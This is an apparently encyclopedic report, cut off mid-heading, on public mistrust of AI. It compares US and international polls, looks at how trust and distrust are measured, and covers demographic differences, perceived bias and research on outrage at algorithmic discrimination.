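# Public mistrust of AI and its effect on adoption and regulation

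## What does it mean to distrust AI, and how is it measured?

Public mistrust of artificial intelligence (AI) is the widespread expectation that AI systems, or the organisations that build and run them, will fail or harm people. Many people use AI despite this mistrust. In 2026, 51% of US adults polled for Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* said they had used AI tools to research topics they were curious about, up from 37% a year earlier. Only 21% thought they could trust AI-generated information most or almost all of the time.

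Three common reasons people give for distrusting AI are that it is biased, that outsiders cannot see how it works or when someone is using it, and that it takes data, creative work, jobs and electricity from people who do not share the gains. Generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images, sound or video on request, has added fake and mass-produced pictures to the list. Companies and governments pay attention to distrust largely because they suspect it affects how fast AI spreads and how strictly the law regulates it. This is hard to test, partly because of what "trust" can mean.

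### Trust, distrust and trustworthiness

Trust is a willingness to rely on a system or organisation when it could let you down. According to *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024), the definition that AI researchers use most comes from older work on automation. It similarly treats trust as an attitude that is meaningful only when a person faces uncertainty and is vulnerable. Distrust (or mistrust) is the expectation that the system or organisation will fail or harm you, so someone who has never thought about AI neither trusts nor distrusts it.

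Trustworthiness differs from trust in that it concerns whether a system deserves to be trusted. Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, point out that a system can be more or less trustworthy than it seems. Engineers can make a system more reliable, but the public still forms its own impression, often from very little information. Researchers call trust calibrated when it matches trustworthiness, and by the same logic distrust of an untrustworthy system is warranted.

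Adoption, finally, means actual use of AI by a person, firm or public body, whatever they think of it.

Some philosophers argue that we can rely on a machine but not trust it, because only a person can betray us. Ordinary speakers don't seem to share this objection. Everett and colleagues cite a preprint in which participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon". Still, the objection raises a useful doubt about what polls measure, since a respondent who says she distrusts AI may be thinking of the people who sell it.

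### Distrust of what?

People who say they distrust AI can mean at least four things. They may distrust the answers AI gives, the companies that make it, the government that is supposed to oversee those companies, or AI's effect on society. One person's opinions on these can differ sharply. The *AI Adoption Report* (2026) from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, found that half of US adults had at least some trust in information from AI, and 54% expected AI to make society worse over the next 20 years. Among those who trusted the information, 39% expected a worse society. AP-NORC (2026), a polling centre that NORC runs with the Associated Press, likewise found that confidence in AI-generated information had improved, yet 52% of adults expected AI to do more harm than good over the next decade, while 14% expected more good than harm.

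Many people, including many AI experts, distrust the companies that develop and use AI. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) cites a 2025 Pew Research Center survey in which 59% of the US public had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Among AI experts the figure was 55%, so ignorance of how AI works is unlikely to fully explain the distrust. When Quinnipiac University (2026) asked respondents whether the people and organisations leading AI development represent their interests, 5% said yes and 47% said no. Most of the rest said they did not know enough to answer.

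In the same poll, 74% thought the government was not doing enough to regulate AI. In Britain, Computing's *The age of mistrust, and why it’s AI’s biggest problem* reports that 84% of the public fear the government will put its partnerships with large technology companies ahead of the public interest.

*Conditional Values* (2026) warns that trust in a system's competence, in technology companies and in regulators are not interchangeable, and that people who see their institutions as corrupt may welcome AI as a less corrupt alternative. Low trust in government could therefore push opinion of AI in either direction, although much of the research assumes that trust in institutions and trust in AI rise and fall together.

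Trust also varies by task and industry. The polling company YouGov found in December 2025 that 31% of US adults trusted AI at least somewhat to recommend things or provide information, but only 18% trusted it to make decisions or take actions. Trust ranged from 19% in finance to 31% in leisure and entertainment.

### Three polls, three answers

The wording of a question can change the result substantially, even when the object of trust stays the same. Three US polls taken within five months of each other all asked about information from AI, and their headline figures for trust were 50%, 21% and 5%.

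| Pollster | What it asked | Answers | Sample and method |
|---|---|---|---|
| NORC | "In general, how much do you trust the information provided by AI?" | A lot 5%, some 45%, not much 31%, none at all 19% | 1,090 adults, 7–9 November 2025, AmeriSpeak panel |
| YouGov | How far people trust AI when it comes to "making recommendations or providing information" | A lot 5%, somewhat 26%, neutral 23%, not much 19%, not at all 22% | 1,287 adults, 4 December 2025, online, weighted |
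| Quinnipiac University | How much of the time people think they "can trust the information generated by AI" | Almost all 3%, most 18%, only some 49%, hardly ever 27% | 1,397 adults, 19–23 March 2026, random dialling, live interviewers, margin of error ±3.3 points |

Trust almost certainly did not collapse over the winter. Quinnipiac had asked the same question in April 2025 and got 22%, one point from its later result. The other two polls were taken between those two surveys.

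Part of the gap between the YouGov and NORC figures comes from which answers are counted. YouGov's 5% covers only its most positive answer, and NORC's most positive answer also drew 5%. Nearly all of NORC's 50% answered "some". Including YouGov's "somewhat" answers raises its figure to 31%. YouGov also offered a neutral option, which 23% chose, while NORC made everyone lean one way or the other. If YouGov's neutral respondents had split evenly, its total would have been about 42%, not far from NORC's 50%.

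Quinnipiac asks how often people can trust AI, not how much they trust it. Someone who uses a chatbot every day and double-checks half of what it produces would probably tell NORC that she has "some" trust, and NORC would count her among the trusting. She would tell Quinnipiac that she can trust AI "only some of the time", and Quinnipiac would count her among the 76% who trust it rarely or only sometimes. It would be equally accurate to group the "only some of the time" answers with the more trusting ones and report that 70% trust AI at least some of the time.

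The most negative answers are much closer together, at 19%, 22% and 27%. So roughly a fifth to a quarter of US adults reject AI's information more or less outright. A much larger group trusts it with reservations, and pollsters can count that group as either trusting or distrusting.

Poll results also depend on who answers. In a probability sample, every member of the population has a known chance of selection. Quinnipiac gets one by dialling random landline and mobile numbers, and NORC by recruiting its AmeriSpeak panel from a random sample of households. YouGov uses an opt-in panel, made up of people who chose to sign up, and weights their answers to match the country on age, race, gender, education and region. Weighting cannot correct for traits the pollster did not measure, and people who volunteer for online surveys may well be more at ease with technology than other people. That would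 tend to inflate trust in AI, but YouGov found less trust than NORC did, so the sampling method probably does not explain the gap between them.

Online polls can use probability-based panels rather than opt-in samples. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), for instance, reports on 1,320 adults from such a panel who answered online.

### Scales with more than one dimension

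Psychologists are wary of single questions like these and prefer questionnaires with many items. The one they use most for AI dates from 2000 and was written for automation in general. It has twelve statements, seven favourable to the system and five unfavourable, and its designers treated trust and distrust as opposite ends of a single scale. Scharowski and colleagues tested this assumption by asking 1,485 people to watch and rate interactions with both trustworthy and untrustworthy AI. A single score per person fit the answers poorly, while separate scores for trust and distrust fit acceptably well.

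A person can have high trust and high distrust in AI at the same time. For example, she may trust a chatbot to fix her grammar but expect it to invent a legal citation. A poll that uses a single scale from "a lot" of trust to "none" can't record both attitudes. Researchers have mostly neglected distrust. Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that only 6% of papers on how people interact with AI measured it.

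Newer scales divide trust further. *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) surveyed people in China and the United States and found four dimensions: emotional trust, trust in competence, belief in the system's benevolence and integrity, and perceived risk. *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China* (Lai, Ran and colleagues, 2026) found three, covering usefulness, responsiveness and transparency. Interviewees also raised privacy, copyright and the accountability of institutions, but the paper treats these as surrounding concerns and its final ten-item scale does not score them. A novelist who is angry that a chatbot was trained on her books could therefore still get a high trust score for it.

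### Saying and doing

All these instruments record what people say, but people can act as if they trust AI more or less than they say they do. Everett and colleagues describe studies in which people said they trusted an AI system but then did not use it, often because the stakes felt high. They also cite a cross-cultural preprint whose participants said they trusted AI less than humans for moral advice, yet changed their judgements about as much after hearing from either. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) reports interviews with students who complained that AI made up facts and was weak at mathematics but relied on it anyway, partly because asking a human expert was socially harder. Lai and colleagues note that people may also use AI without trusting it because it is convenient, their employer requires it or they have no alternative.

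How much people rely on an AI assistant can depend only loosely on how good it is. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants answered hard reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with an AI assistant. The researchers had secretly instructed some assistants to always argue for the right answer and others to always argue for the wrong one. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the good assistant 67% of the time and the bad one 21%. Without that feedback, they followed the bad assistant 48% of the time and the good one 38%. These were quiz questions with little at stake, and the first experiment used only undergraduates, but people often lack such feedback in daily life too.

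The same team found that participants followed AI advisers more often than human ones, by 83% to 65%. This is the opposite of algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject advice from an algorithm that one would accept from a person. Aversion differs from distrust because it is a comparison, so somebody who distrusts AI and estate agents equally has no aversion to AI. *Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) pooled 440 results from 76,142 people and found an average aversion of about a fifth of a standard deviation. This means that roughly 58% of people dealing with a human respond more favourably than the average person dealing with AI, compared with 50% if there were no aversion. The effect was stronger for robots, weaker in more realistic studies and close to zero in the most recent years. Another pooled analysis, which MIT Sloan describes, covered more than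 160 studies and found that people prefer AI when they think it more capable than a human and the task needs no personal touch, such as predicting product sales.

### A drag on progress, or good sense?

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who founded the training company DeepLearning.AI, calls the public's concerns about AI potentially "a significant drag on progress" in *Why People Don’t Trust AI and What To Do About It*, a letter published on 3 December 2025 in the company's newsletter, The Batch. He expects individuals to adopt AI slowly, communities to block projects such as data centres, and popular anger to produce laws that hamper development. Brookings' *Why people mistrust AI advancements*, which followed an experiment on trust in news of AI advances, also warns that low trust could bring hasty or overly restrictive rules, or even bans.

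As evidence, Ng cites a survey by the publicity firm Edelman in which 70% of Americans who rarely use AI gave trust as an issue, while 55% cited motivation and access. But people are not always good judges of why they don't do something. Frequent users also trust AI more, for example in NORC's data, but this is equally consistent with trust leading to use and with use building trust. A single survey cannot rule out the second possibility, known as reverse causation.

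Others reply that much of the distrust is warranted. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) argues that when a system has a poor record or opaque training data, the evidence supports withholding belief. A computer scientist quoted by Quinnipiac University (2025) called the public's low trust in AI information "reassuring". Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues (2025), in *Healthy distrust in AI systems*, go further. They imagine a health insurer that sets premiums using a system that estimates a person's risk of illness and has passed every independent check for accuracy and fairness. The customer still has good reason for distrust, because the insurer profits when the estimates run high, and improving the software would not change that.

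Knowles and Richards (2021), in *The Sanction of Authority*, attribute public distrust of AI to missing institutions. People can't personally inspect every AI system they encounter, just as they can't check their surgeon's training. They trust medicine because somebody enforces its rules, and Knowles and Richards argue that the public has good reason to withhold trust from AI until it has comparable rules, audits and penalties.

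This reply shows that a delay in AI may be worth having, but it doesn't refute the claim that distrust causes one. Ng agrees that the field has to be "genuinely worthy of trust". The reply works well against anyone who treats distrust as a communications problem. It is a weaker defence of the distrust people actually hold, because polls seldom include enough questions to show whether respondents distrust the right systems for the right reasons.

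Knowles and Richards argue that most people are subject to AI rather than users of it, so their distrust will never show up in the market. That was more plausible in 2021 than it is now, when millions of people choose each day whether to open a chatbot, but it still holds for someone whose bank or landlord runs an algorithm on their application. Distrust could slow AI if people decline to use it or avoid products made with it, if hospitals, police forces and other institutions hold back from adopting it, or if officials and legislators restrict it through permits and laws. These routes need different numbers of distrustful people. A few hundred angry residents at a planning meeting may be enough to stop a data centre, whereas one person's refusal to use AI removes only one user.

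## How many people distrust AI, and who are they?

Between about 40% and 55% of US adults take a negative view of AI, depending on the question, and in most surveys they outnumber those who take a positive view. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compared five surveys from 2026, all with probability samples. In the Pew Research Center survey, 52% were more concerned than excited about AI and 9% were more excited than concerned. In Gallup's, 39% thought AI did more harm than good and 9% thought the opposite. Quinnipiac asked a similar question and found 55% and 34%. Its positive share is probably higher because it offered no middle answer, whereas 37% chose one in Pew's survey and 52% did in Gallup's.

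Roser left out opt-in polls, which can be very inaccurate. One found that 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When Pew asked a random sample the same question, the figure was 3%.

Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) is an exception to the negative pattern. In early October, 46% of respondents viewed AI favourably and 45% unfavourably, compared with 42% and 51% a month earlier. Quinnipiac's results barely changed between March and September, so at least some of this one-month swing is probably sampling noise.

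### Most of the rise happened in 2023

Pew has asked since 2021 how the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, give the results by age:

| More concerned than excited (%) | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All US adults | 37 | 38 | 52 | 51 | 50 | 52 |
| Ages 18–29 | 31 | 29 | 42 | 39 | 47 | 55 |
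| Ages 30–49 | 34 | 34 | 48 | 47 | 48 | 51 |
| Ages 50–64 | 41 | 43 | 59 | 56 | 52 | 47 |
| Ages 65 and over | 43 | 45 | 61 | 59 | 56 | 59 |

Nearly all of the rise from 37% to 52% happened between December 2022 and August 2023, while the public was getting to know ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released at the end of November 2022. News reports often present the rise as gradual, but the overall figure has hardly moved since August 2023. Pew's 2021 survey asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs", and Pew later changed that wording. According to Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026), the December 2022 survey already used the current wording and the figure was 38%, so the new wording can't explain the jump.

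In Gallup's survey with Bentley University, the share of US adults who think AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026 (*Americans Cool Toward AI*, 2026). Trust in businesses to use AI responsibly rose from 21% to 31% over the same two years, then fell to 27% in 2026.

Gallup found that opinion had softened when Pew didn't because their questions differ. Someone can move from "more harm than good" to "equal amounts of harm and good" while still feeling more concerned than excited. In both surveys, negative opinion in 2026 was almost exactly where it was in 2023. Overall distrust of AI in the United States has been high for three years, but it hasn't risen steadily.

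Pew found that 71% of adults expect AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. In an AP-NORC poll from September, 64% of respondents said AI was developing too quickly, a quarter said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*).

### Young adults have soured fastest

In 2024, adults under 30 were the least worried age group in Pew's survey by eight points. In 2026, they were more worried than people aged 50 to 64 and nearly as worried as people over 65. In Gallup's surveys, the share of under-30s who think AI does more harm than good fell from 30% in 2023 to 27%, then rose to 36% and 47%. The share who trust businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 30% to 20% in the last year, and 41% now have no such trust at all.

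Young people were therefore already turning against AI between 2023 and 2025, when Gallup found adults overall becoming less negative about it. That overall shift must have come entirely from people aged 30 and over. If under-30s make up about a fifth of adults, the share of older people who thought AI did more harm than good fell from about 43% in 2023 to 30% in 2025, before rising to 37%.

Many young adults must have changed their minds since 2024, although these surveys don't show how individuals changed. Pew's published figures work as a repeated cross-section, a survey that asks the same questions of different people each time. Some people who were under 30 in 2024 have since turned 30, and teenagers have taken their place. But only about a sixth of a twelve-year age band is replaced in two years. For turnover alone to produce a 16-point rise, nearly everyone who left the group would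 have to have been unconcerned and nearly everyone who joined it concerned.

Adults under 30 use AI more than any other age group. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, surveyed 5,119 US adults for Pew in February and found that 66% of under-30s used chatbots, compared with 23% of over-65s. Yet 48% of under-30s expected AI to be bad for society over the next 20 years, compared with 35% of over-65s. Part of this gap is because older people were more often unsure (21% against 8%). Among people who gave an opinion, the figures are about 52% and 44%.

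Fear for jobs may help explain the change. Between 2025 and 2026, the share of under-30s who told Gallup that AI would reduce the number of US jobs rose from 62% to 75%. But a general belief that jobs will disappear can't explain why young people are more negative about AI than Americans aged 30 to 64, because Pew found that both groups expect job losses equally often. The belief may weigh more on someone looking for a first job, as the information systems professor Marco Marabelli suggests in Bentley University's *Business in Society Report 2026*. He adds that young people care more about the electricity and water that data centres use. The report's survey did not test either explanation.

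The reversal may be mostly American. The Economics Observatory, a British site that explains economic research, notes that in every country in a 2025 Pew survey, people aged 50 and over were more likely to be worried about AI than people aged 18 to 34. In the UK the figures were 46% and 31%, and in Greece 59% and 18%.

### Party, gender, education and income

Republicans used to be the more worried party. In 2021 and 2023, the share who were more concerned than excited about AI was about 15 points higher among Republicans than Democrats, according to Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (2025). By 2025 the parties were level, and in June 2026 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans were more concerned than excited. The gap is much wider on some other questions. In the AP-NORC poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said AI was developing too quickly. In YouGov's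 *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans considered the risks of AI very serious.

Some of this distrust probably has little to do with AI. Between 2024 and 2026, as the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican, the share of Democrats with little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively rose by 20 points to 74%, while among Republicans it fell from 70% to 61%. Democrats have also become more sceptical of AI companies, though, and 65% of them now lack confidence in those companies, compared with 53% of Republicans. Two years earlier the parties did not differ. Only around one in ten people in each party are more excited than concerned about AI.

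Women are more negative about AI than men. In the February Pew survey, 33% of women expected AI to affect them badly and 17% expected it to affect them well, compared with 27% and 29% of men. Women were also more likely to think AI was advancing too quickly (68% to 58%). Almost equal shares of women and men now use chatbots (47% and 50%), so the difference is no longer because fewer women have tried AI. Men are, however, more likely to use chatbots every day.

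Richer Americans are more hopeful about AI. Of upper-income adults, 34% expected to benefit from it personally, twice the share of lower-income adults. Lower-income adults were only a little more likely to expect harm (32% against 24%), but far more likely to say they didn't know.

Education is less straightforwardly related to distrust. In Pew's 25-country survey, people with less education were more likely to be worried about AI (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025, *Concern and excitement about AI*). In the United States, however, people with more education are more likely to want tougher rules. In a 2025 survey covering all 50 states, 46% of college graduates thought federal regulation of AI would not go far enough, compared with 34% of people with a high school education or less. People may be fairly relaxed about AI because they expect the law to deal with its dangers, or they may like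 the technology and still want strict laws for it.

Asian Americans are the only ethnic group in Pew's data who are more hopeful than fearful about AI's effect on their own lives, by 41% to 20%. Their greater optimism remained after Pew accounted for age, gender, income and education. The survey included only Asian Americans who speak English.

Hearing more about AI does not seem to make people less negative about it. Among Americans who had heard a lot about AI, 39% expected it to harm society, about the same as the 41% among those who had heard a little, although those who had heard a lot were more likely to expect it to do good.

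### Differences between countries

The largest international comparison comes from the University of Melbourne and the accounting and consulting firm KPMG, which helped pay for it. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and mid-January 2025. Stanford HAI's annual collection of data on AI, the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), reports that 53% of employees across all the countries trusted AI for work. In most of North America and Europe the figure was between 40% and 48%. It was much higher in India, China, Nigeria, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, where more than 80% said they regularly used AI at work.

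The polling firm Ipsos found a similar divide when it surveyed 23,216 adults in 30 countries in spring 2025. People in China and Indonesia were the most excited about AI products, and fewer than half of them were nervous. North Americans and Europeans were generally less excited and more nervous. Trust in government to regulate AI responsibly ranged from 81% in Singapore to 31% in the United States. But nervousness rose by 14 points in a single year in India, one of the more optimistic countries, the largest increase of any country surveyed.

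Across all 30 countries, 59% of respondents thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, up from 52% in 2022. Over the same period, the share who said these products made them nervous rose from 39% to 52%. The list of countries surveyed has changed, so these trends are approximate, but they suggest that optimism and nervousness about AI can increase at the same time.

Europeans seem less pessimistic than Americans about AI's effect on daily life. Lahiri, in *AI has failed to win people's trust. Its makers?*, describes a survey for the European Commission in which 55% of EU citizens expected AI to have a positive effect on daily life over the next 20 years and 35% expected a negative one. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 34% of Americans expected AI to do more good than harm in their day-to-day lives and 53% expected more harm than good. The two questions were worded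 differently, but the gap is large. Still, 66% of Europeans think AI will destroy more jobs than it creates, and 84% want AI and robots to be carefully managed.

Pessimism about AI's effect on jobs is also common beyond rich countries. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) reports that people in a 37-country Pew survey were pessimistic overall about both jobs and economic inequality.

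### Why is trust higher in emerging economies?

Trust in AI may not be higher in poorer countries, or not by as much as the surveys suggest. The Melbourne study took place online, and people who answer online surveys in poorer countries are unusually urban and educated, as was clearly the case in Nigeria. The study found the highest workplace use of AI in emerging economies, but in the AI Index's data on whole populations, adoption rises with national income. The online samples probably overstate AI use in poorer countries, and they may overstate trust too.

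Sampling can't fully explain the differences between countries, which remained after the researchers controlled for age and education. Online respondents may differ from their neighbours in other ways, but almost everyone in Singapore and the United Arab Emirates is online, and people there are still unusually favourable to AI. If the differences arose because people in some countries agree more readily with any survey statement, reported nervousness would rise along with reported excitement, which is not what Ipsos found in China and Indonesia.

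The Economics Observatory describes three explanations, from a study of 14,000 workers in 31 countries, for why workers in richer countries are warier of AI. People in poorer countries may see AI as a way to modernise industries and make up for a shortage of skills, whereas people in richer countries worry more that it will replace them. Workers in richer countries may also know more about the dangers of information technology. Finally, generative AI automates service tasks, which make up a larger share of work in rich countries.

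The explanations based on jobs fit the available evidence best. In Ipsos data, more than 60% of people in India, Nigeria and Mexico expected AI to create more jobs than it eliminated, while 67% of Americans expected it to eliminate jobs. The idea that knowing about technology makes people cautious looks weaker, because hearing about AI makes little difference to negative views in the United States.

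These explanations don't hold for every rich or poor country. Singapore is wealthy and optimistic about AI. More than 60% of people in Japan and South Korea, both rich, also expected AI to create more jobs than it destroyed. Roughly half of Brazilians told Pew in 2025 that they were more concerned than excited about AI, a share similar to that of Americans. Trust in government may also matter, since people in Southeast Asia are confident both in AI and in their governments' ability to regulate it. But a correlation across a few dozen countries can't show whether one causes the other.

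### Why Reddit looks more trusting

To measure trust without a survey, Pessianzadeh, Sultana and colleagues at Drexel University collected 230,576 Reddit posts about generative AI, written between November 2022 and June 2025 (*In Generative AI We (Dis)Trust*, 2025). They paid people to label a sample as expressing trust, distrust, both or neither, then used language models to classify the rest. Trust and distrust were nearly balanced throughout, with trust slightly ahead.

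This is consistent with the surveys because the posts came from 39 forums that the researchers chose for their focus on AI and related technologies, including ones devoted to ChatGPT and OpenAI. Most people who join a ChatGPT forum use ChatGPT. The study also counted posts rather than people, so enthusiasts who posted every day had more influence on the result than people who posted rarely, and sceptics who never visited had none.

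The posts also differed in subject, since most of the trust and distrust in them concerned whether the software worked. The most common reason for either was personal experience. One example of distrust is a complaint that GPT-4 had suddenly become slow and kept returning errors, from a customer who may well rely on it every day. An example of trust came from somebody who enjoyed having ChatGPT explain technical matters as if advising a medieval noble. Neither post is much evidence of whether its writer expects AI to be good for society. The posts are more comparable to the NORC poll on information from AI, in which US adults were evenly split between trust and distrust.

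The labels were rough, too. Five people read each post in the sample, and the researchers discarded posts on which fewer than three agreed. All five agreed on only a quarter of the rest. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the labellers scored 0.42. A slight lead for trust could easily depend on how they separated trust from distrust. The data also end in June 2025, so they miss the most recent worsening of young Americans' opinion of AI. The study is better evidence of what users praise and complain about than of how many people distrust AI.

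### Which worries rank highest?

Jobs, privacy and loss of control come out near the top in US surveys, alongside distrust of the people in charge of AI companies.

| View | US adults who hold it | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| AI will reduce the number of US jobs over the next ten years | 79% | Gallup, May 2026 |
| Little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies | 74% | Quinnipiac University, September 2026 |
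| Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% | Quinnipiac University, September 2026 |
| AI will make personal information less secure | About 70% | Gottfried and colleagues, February 2026 |
| AI is developing too quickly | 64% | Labow, September 2026 |

The order is only a rough guide, because each figure comes from a different question. People can expect job losses without worrying about them. The 73% who were concerned about human survival include 35% who were only "somewhat" concerned, and Quinnipiac asked soon after prominent warnings about rogue AI agents. When Quinnipiac made Americans choose, 52% were more worried about humans using AI to do harm and 33% about AI agents acting on their own.

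Bias seems to be less of a concern than privacy. In the Ipsos survey of 30 countries, 55% of respondents trusted AI not to discriminate against any group, while 48% trusted that companies using AI would protect their personal data. It is harder to tell how much secrecy about AI use bothers people. In the same survey, 79% said that companies should have to disclose their use of AI, more than agreed with any other statement, but respondents could easily agree with this without being much bothered by secrecy.

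Extraction, the complaint that AI companies take things from people who don't share the gains, overlaps with the biggest worries about AI, which include losing jobs and personal data. Other parts of the complaint have less consistent support. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults wanted the government to make protecting workers and keeping AI under human control a high priority, with similar shares among Democrats and Republicans. The two parties were much further apart on whether it should prioritise limiting AI's harm to the environment.

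## Does perceived bias make people distrust AI?

Measured bias is a measurable difference in how a system treats groups, usually a higher error rate for one group than another. Perceived bias is people's belief that the system treats groups unfairly. Either can exist without the other. *AI, Bias, and Inclusion* (Talukdar and Salmani, 2026) describes a healthcare algorithm that judged how ill patients were by how much their care had cost. Black patients had historically had less access to care, so their care had cost less, and the algorithm gave them lower priority than white patients who were less ill. It did not use race as an input, and a patient would have had no way of noticing the bias.

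Bias is hard to perceive because it shows up across many cases and most people see only their own. Talukdar and Salmani asked ChatGPT, using the now outdated GPT-3.5, for 360 short stories about a day in the life of someone in a given job. The prompts didn't mention gender, but 38 of the 40 construction workers were men and 36 of the 40 nurses were women. Someone who asked for only one story about a nurse would have seen nothing odd in it.

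People who believe that an AI system discriminates against people like them already distrust it, since they expect it to harm them. It is less clear how common this belief is or whether it makes people prefer a human decision-maker.

### Biased compared with whom?

Most Americans worry about bias in AI. In Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, based on surveys from 2024, 55% of both US adults and AI experts were extremely or very concerned about bias. Among US adults, 56% said the same about job losses and 66% about people getting inaccurate information.

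But such questions don't mention the alternative, which is usually a person with prejudices of their own. For the Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025), 3,513 UK adults from a randomly recruited panel ticked the benefits and concerns they saw in particular uses of AI. In every use listed here, more people expected AI to reduce discrimination than to increase it:

| Use of AI | Expect less discrimination | Expect more discrimination |
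|---|---|---|
| Judging whether someone will repay a loan | 44% | 16% |
| Deciding who is eligible for welfare benefits | 39% | 14% |
| Robots that help with personal care | 37% | 26% |
| Predicting cancer risk from a scan | 32% | 21% |
| Mental health chatbots | 27% | 12% |

This doesn't mean that most people think AI is fair. Respondents could tick as many boxes as they liked, and for loans at least 40% ticked neither of these two. In the same survey's question about chatbots such as ChatGPT, no option compared chatbots with people, and 50% ticked the concern that the system would be biased because of its training data. *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands* (Ipsos, 2025) likewise found that only a little over half of respondents trusted AI not to discriminate, but even fewer (45%) trusted other people not to.

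The British respondents were much more bothered by a different kind of unfairness. About 60% worried that AI would be worse than bank staff or welfare officers at taking account of individual circumstances. People can worry about being treated as a statistic in this way without thinking that the system favours any race or sex.

In hiring, too, expecting AI to reduce racial bias evidently isn't enough to make Americans want it used. In Pew Research Center's *Most Americans say racial bias is a problem in the workplace* (2023), two-thirds said they would not want to apply for a job where AI helped make the hiring decisions. Yet Capital B, a US news organisation that serves Black communities, reports from the same research that among those who saw racial bias in hiring as a problem, more than half thought AI would improve the situation and 13% thought it would make it worse.

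### Do the groups most at risk distrust AI more?

Among Americans who saw racial bias in hiring as a problem, Black respondents were the least likely to think AI would help, though more of them thought it would help (47%) than thought it would make things worse (20%). The share who thought it would help was 54% among white and Hispanic respondents and 64% among Asian Americans.

In Britain, 71% of Black respondents were concerned about the use of AI to decide who gets welfare benefits, compared with 59% of the public. Black respondents were also more likely to think that the drawbacks of most uses outweighed the benefits, but this difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for income, education and other traits. The survey had only 198 Black respondents, so it could easily have missed a real difference. The wariness did not extend to general-purpose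 chatbots, which about 80% of Black respondents and the same share of Asian respondents saw as beneficial, compared with 63% of the public.

In a Pew Research Center survey in the United States, only 22% of women said the people who design AI take women's views into account at least somewhat well, compared with 33% of men. Among all adults, 40% said this about white people's views, 19% about Black people's and 17% about Hispanic people's, with roughly four in ten or more unsure. Women in the general public were hardly more worried than men about bias itself, but the gender gap in this worry was large among AI experts.

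Perceived bias does not seem to be a main cause of distrust. If it were, these surveys would probably show a much wider gap in trust between the people most exposed to discrimination and everyone else.

### Discrimination by an algorithm causes less outrage

People tend to be less angry about discrimination by an algorithm than by a person. In *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination* (2022), Bigman, Wilson and colleagues asked Americans to read about a technology company that hired almost no women and whose first round of screening had systematically rated women lower than men. Half read that a human resources specialist did the screening, and half that a self-learning algorithm did.

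Average outrage was 73 out of 100 at the specialist and 61 at the algorithm. The difference is 0.42 standard deviations, so about two-thirds of the people who read about the specialist were more outraged than the average person who read about the algorithm. The researchers found no clear difference among the first 240 participants, so they recruited more, for a final sample of 770. They found the same pattern in five further experiments covering race, age and gender. In the largest, with 1,503 people chosen to resemble the UK population, the difference was smaller, at 0.26 standard deviations, which is probably the best estimate for the general public.

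The likely explanation is that people don't think an algorithm can dislike women. Participants rated the specialist's prejudice at 75 out of 100 and the algorithm's at 59, and this difference statistically accounted for the gap in outrage. In another of the experiments, people were angrier about a biased algorithm if its programmers were men at a company known for sexism. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023) similarly reports that participants blamed an AI system's developer and user more when the system gave a discriminatory reason for its decision, but did not blame the system itself any more.

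People who are less outraged by discrimination from an algorithm may still distrust algorithms. In a third study, Bigman and colleagues measured 458 participants' anger at a company before and after they learned of any discrimination in its hiring. Beforehand, anger averaged 24 out of 100 if the company used an algorithm to screen applicants and 11 if it used a person. Afterwards, the averages were 65 and 60, a difference small enough to be due to chance. So people disliked algorithmic hiring before they heard about any bias, and news of bias increased their anger less than when a person was to blame.

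Companies also received less credit for fair hiring when they used an algorithm. Participants viewed a company that hired unusually many women less positively if an algorithm had done the screening (42 out of 100) than if a person had (51). If this holds outside the laboratory, a company that removes bias from its software should expect only a modest gain in public opinion.

Knowing about AI doesn't seem to make people angrier at biased algorithms. Among 155 workers at Norwegian technology companies, average outrage at bias was 6.2 out of 7 when it came from an algorithm and 6.6 when it came from a person. The gap was widest among workers who considered themselves knowledgeable about AI, while those who reported knowing less were about equally outraged by both.

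*People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans* (Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson, 2022) reported contrary results from four studies with 1,252 participants, who thought an algorithm was more motivated by sexism than a person who did the same thing. Weaker outrage at algorithms is still the better-supported finding, because the outrage experiments drew on several thousand people and the contrary results were presented as a conference poster. But Bigman worked on both, and the contradiction suggests that the result depends on details of the story people read. All of these participants were judging invented cases, and an applicant whom an algorithm has just rejected may react quite differently.

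### Distrust of claims to neutrality

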